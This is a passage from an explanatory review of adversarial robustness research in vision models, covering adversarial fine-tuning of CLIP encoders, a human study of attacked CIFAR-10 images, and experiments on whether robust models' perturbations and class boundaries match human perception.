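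Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*. They fine-tuned each encoder on ImageNet for five epochs with two-step PGD at ℓ∞ 1/255, then tested it with ten-step PGD at the same budget. The table includes two datasets that were not part of the fine-tuning, one of pets and one of cars:

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, PGD | Pets, clean | Pets, PGD | Cars, clean | Cars, PGD |
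|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.7% | 1.2% | 87.4% | 1.0% | 52.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 34.9% | 18.9% | 62.1% | 38.4% | 20.9% | 8.8% |
| PMG-AFT | 36.1% | 21.4% | 65.9% | 41.2% | 25.4% | 11.7% |
| FARE | 48.8% | 14.0% | 79.4% | 31.1% | 38.7% | 6.8% |

Some robustness carried over to classifying pets and cars, but with a large loss of clean accuracy. On ImageNet, TeCoA lost about 25 points of clean accuracy and gained 18 points of accuracy under attack. FARE kept more clean accuracy but was less robust. The attack could change each pixel value by only one brightness level, a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget, and AutoAttack would probably lower the robust accuracies further.

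CLIP-style training can exceed these figures. AdvXL's largest model reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet at 4/255, but short fine-tuning uses far less data and computation.

Changing the fine-tuning data can help. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes AdvFLYP, which attacks web images and trains the encoder to match them with their real captions, as in CLIP's original training. Over 14 datasets, a ViT-B/16 encoder averaged 56.1% accuracy on clean images, 35.1% under PGD and 33.6% under AutoAttack, with both attacks at ℓ∞ 1/255. The small gap between the attacks suggests that PGD did not greatly overstate robustness here. Using the same loss with ImageNet images did not improve robustness or clean accuracy, so the web images and captions seem to matter.

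A perturbation that separates an image from one text description may work less well when the description is worded differently. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* therefore uses richer descriptions to compute the training attacks, so that the adversarial examples depend less on the exact wording.

*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) calls preserving clean accuracy a critical open problem. The paper links robustness to attention patterns in the first Transformer block that depend little on the input. Its method, R-Adapt, adds such a pattern to an existing model's first block. The pattern can come from an adversarially fine-tuned model, from new training, or from the original model's response to a plain white image. The last option needs no training, which saves compute but leaves the model without any exposure to attacks.

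*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder once and swaps it into LLaVA, which avoids the compute needed to fine-tune a separate encoder for every use. The tests cover classification, captioning and answering questions about images, so they can show whether one robust encoder helps several tasks. However, a language model that learned to use the original encoder may lose accuracy when its inputs change.

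There is little evidence from deployed systems. The experiments above use public datasets and give the attacker direct control of the image file, usually with full knowledge of the model. A real attacker may not know the model, and a camera, image compression or resizing may weaken the perturbation. But a real attacker also need not keep the perturbation within 1/255 or 4/255. Benchmark results therefore do not show how often attacks on a product would succeed, or how much adversarial training would reduce the harm.

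### People and adversarial CIFAR-10 images

Adversarial training assumes that attacks never change what a person sees in an image. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this assumption on the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255. Judging from its clean accuracy, the model misclassified about 630 of these even without the attack.

Three members of the research group assigned each of the 2,629 attacked images to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They worked in batches of 100 over several days, then did the same for the clean versions. OpenAI's GPT-4 also classified the attacked images.

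The participants' average accuracy was 25% lower on attacked images than on clean ones. They classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, while GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues then assumed that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the model had got right under attack, which gives an estimated human accuracy of 90.46% on the full test set.

Next they identified images that no longer fitted their labels. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges classified it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people and the model made the same mistake, for example when a horse had come to look like a dog. The rest were too unclear to recognise. Removing the invalid images raised the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate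 for people to 96.46%.

The estimate for people is close to the 89.8% ceiling that the group's scaling law predicts for models. The match could be partly a coincidence, since the trial had only three people, all of them researchers on the project. The estimate also does not measure how people would perform on images optimised to fool them. The attack targeted the model, so it fooled people only when its changes happened to work on them too.

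Even so, the trial is good evidence that a budget of 8/255 can sometimes change what a small image shows. Some of the gap between 74% and 100% therefore comes from invalid test images. The same problem can affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looked like either a dog or a horse after a ten-step PGD attack. The result may differ for larger images, and attacking another model would probably produce a different set of invalid images.

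### Whether perturbations look meaningful

Attacks on robust models often produce recognisable shapes, whereas those on ordinary models usually produce noise-like patterns. Some researchers have therefore argued that robust models rely on features closer to those people use. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work by Guy Gaziv and co-authors, in which adversarial examples fooled people more easily when they came from a robust network.

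Debenedetti and colleagues tried to measure this for ViTs. They ran 100-step PGD at ℓ∞ 4/255 on 5,000 ImageNet images, kept only the perturbations, and stretched them to the full brightness range. They then gave the perturbations to ordinary classifiers. If an attack on a dog picture mainly changes the features that make it look like a dog, they reasoned, a classifier should recognise a dog in the perturbation alone. The table gives the share of perturbations for which the image's true class was among the classifier's five highest-scoring classes:

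| Model attacked | ConvNeXt-XL | BEiT-L | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust XCiT-S12 | 43.9% | 49.5% | 40.2% |
| Robust ResNet-50 with GELU | 38.4% | 45.0% | 36.7% |
| Ordinary XCiT-S12 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |

Guessing would give 0.5%, so perturbations for the ordinary models carried almost no recognisable information. Perturbations for the robust models clearly carried some, and slightly more for XCiT than for the ResNet. XCiT was also more robust than the ResNet, so the difference may come from its robustness rather than its architecture.

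This test used classifiers rather than people to assess the perturbations. A perturbation could also be recognisable only because it follows the object's outline. That would show that the robust model uses the object's shape, but not that its boundary between two classes matches a person's.

### Images on which robust models disagree

Reznik and colleagues tested where robust models set that boundary, using a ResNet-101, a ViT-B/16, a ConvNeXt-L and a Swin-L, all trained on ImageNet with three-step PGD at ℓ∞ 4/255. For each pair of models, they searched for images that the two would confidently assign to different classes.

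The images came from BigGAN, a network that generates pictures from a list of numbers u. If f₁ and f₂ are the two models' probabilities and A and B the classes assigned to them, the search minimised

$$-\log f_1(A\mid x(u))-\log f_2(B\mid x(u))$$

This is low only when the first model is confident of A and the second is confident of B. The search tried groups of candidates and used no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it. With eight classes, such as golden retriever, lion and race car, it produced 1,008 images. Sixty people then judged 168 images each, choosing between the two classes and rating their confidence. Ten people saw each image.

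The table shows how often each model agreed with people on the images made with that model. The last column is a score from −1 to 1 that also accounts for how confident the model and the person were. AutoAttack accuracy was measured on 1,000 ImageNet images.

| Model | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Agreement with people | Score with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% | 0.10 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% | 0.15 |
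| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% | 0.07 |
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7% | 48.6% | 0.02 |

People agreed with one another far more often than they agreed with the models. The majority choice of the other nine viewers predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on images where all ten people gave the same answer, the models agreed with them only about half the time. The confidence scores of the two CNNs were slightly but significantly above zero, and those of the two Transformers were not. The differences between the models were not significant.

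The two models behind each image always disagree, so a person who agrees with one must disagree with the other. The models' average agreement with people therefore had to be near 50%. The test could still have identified a model that matched human judgement. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, such a model agreed with people about 86% of the time, and none of the four came close to that.

Models that played no part in making an image give a fairer measure of general agreement. When the researchers tested each of the four models on images made with the other three, agreement with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. Another 17 robust models from RobustBench averaged 67.3%, compared with 81.3% agreement between two people. Among these 17, the more robust models did not agree with people significantly more often.

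Reznik and colleagues conclude that adversarially robust models do not necessarily categorise images as people do. This is compatible with the evidence that robust models' perturbations look meaningful, because a model can share some visual features with people and still categorise unfamiliar images differently. Training at 4/255 constrains a model's predictions only very close to natural images, and the generated images were further away.

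The study also does not show that adversarial training fails to bring models closer to human judgement, because it had no ordinary models for comparison. In earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by Tal Golan, a co-author of the new study, and others, people tended to agree with the robust model when it disagreed with an ordinary one. The same work also found that classifiers that model what images of each class look like predicted human judgements better than those trained only to tell classes apart. Nobody has yet established whether that advantage holds for images like those in ImageNet.
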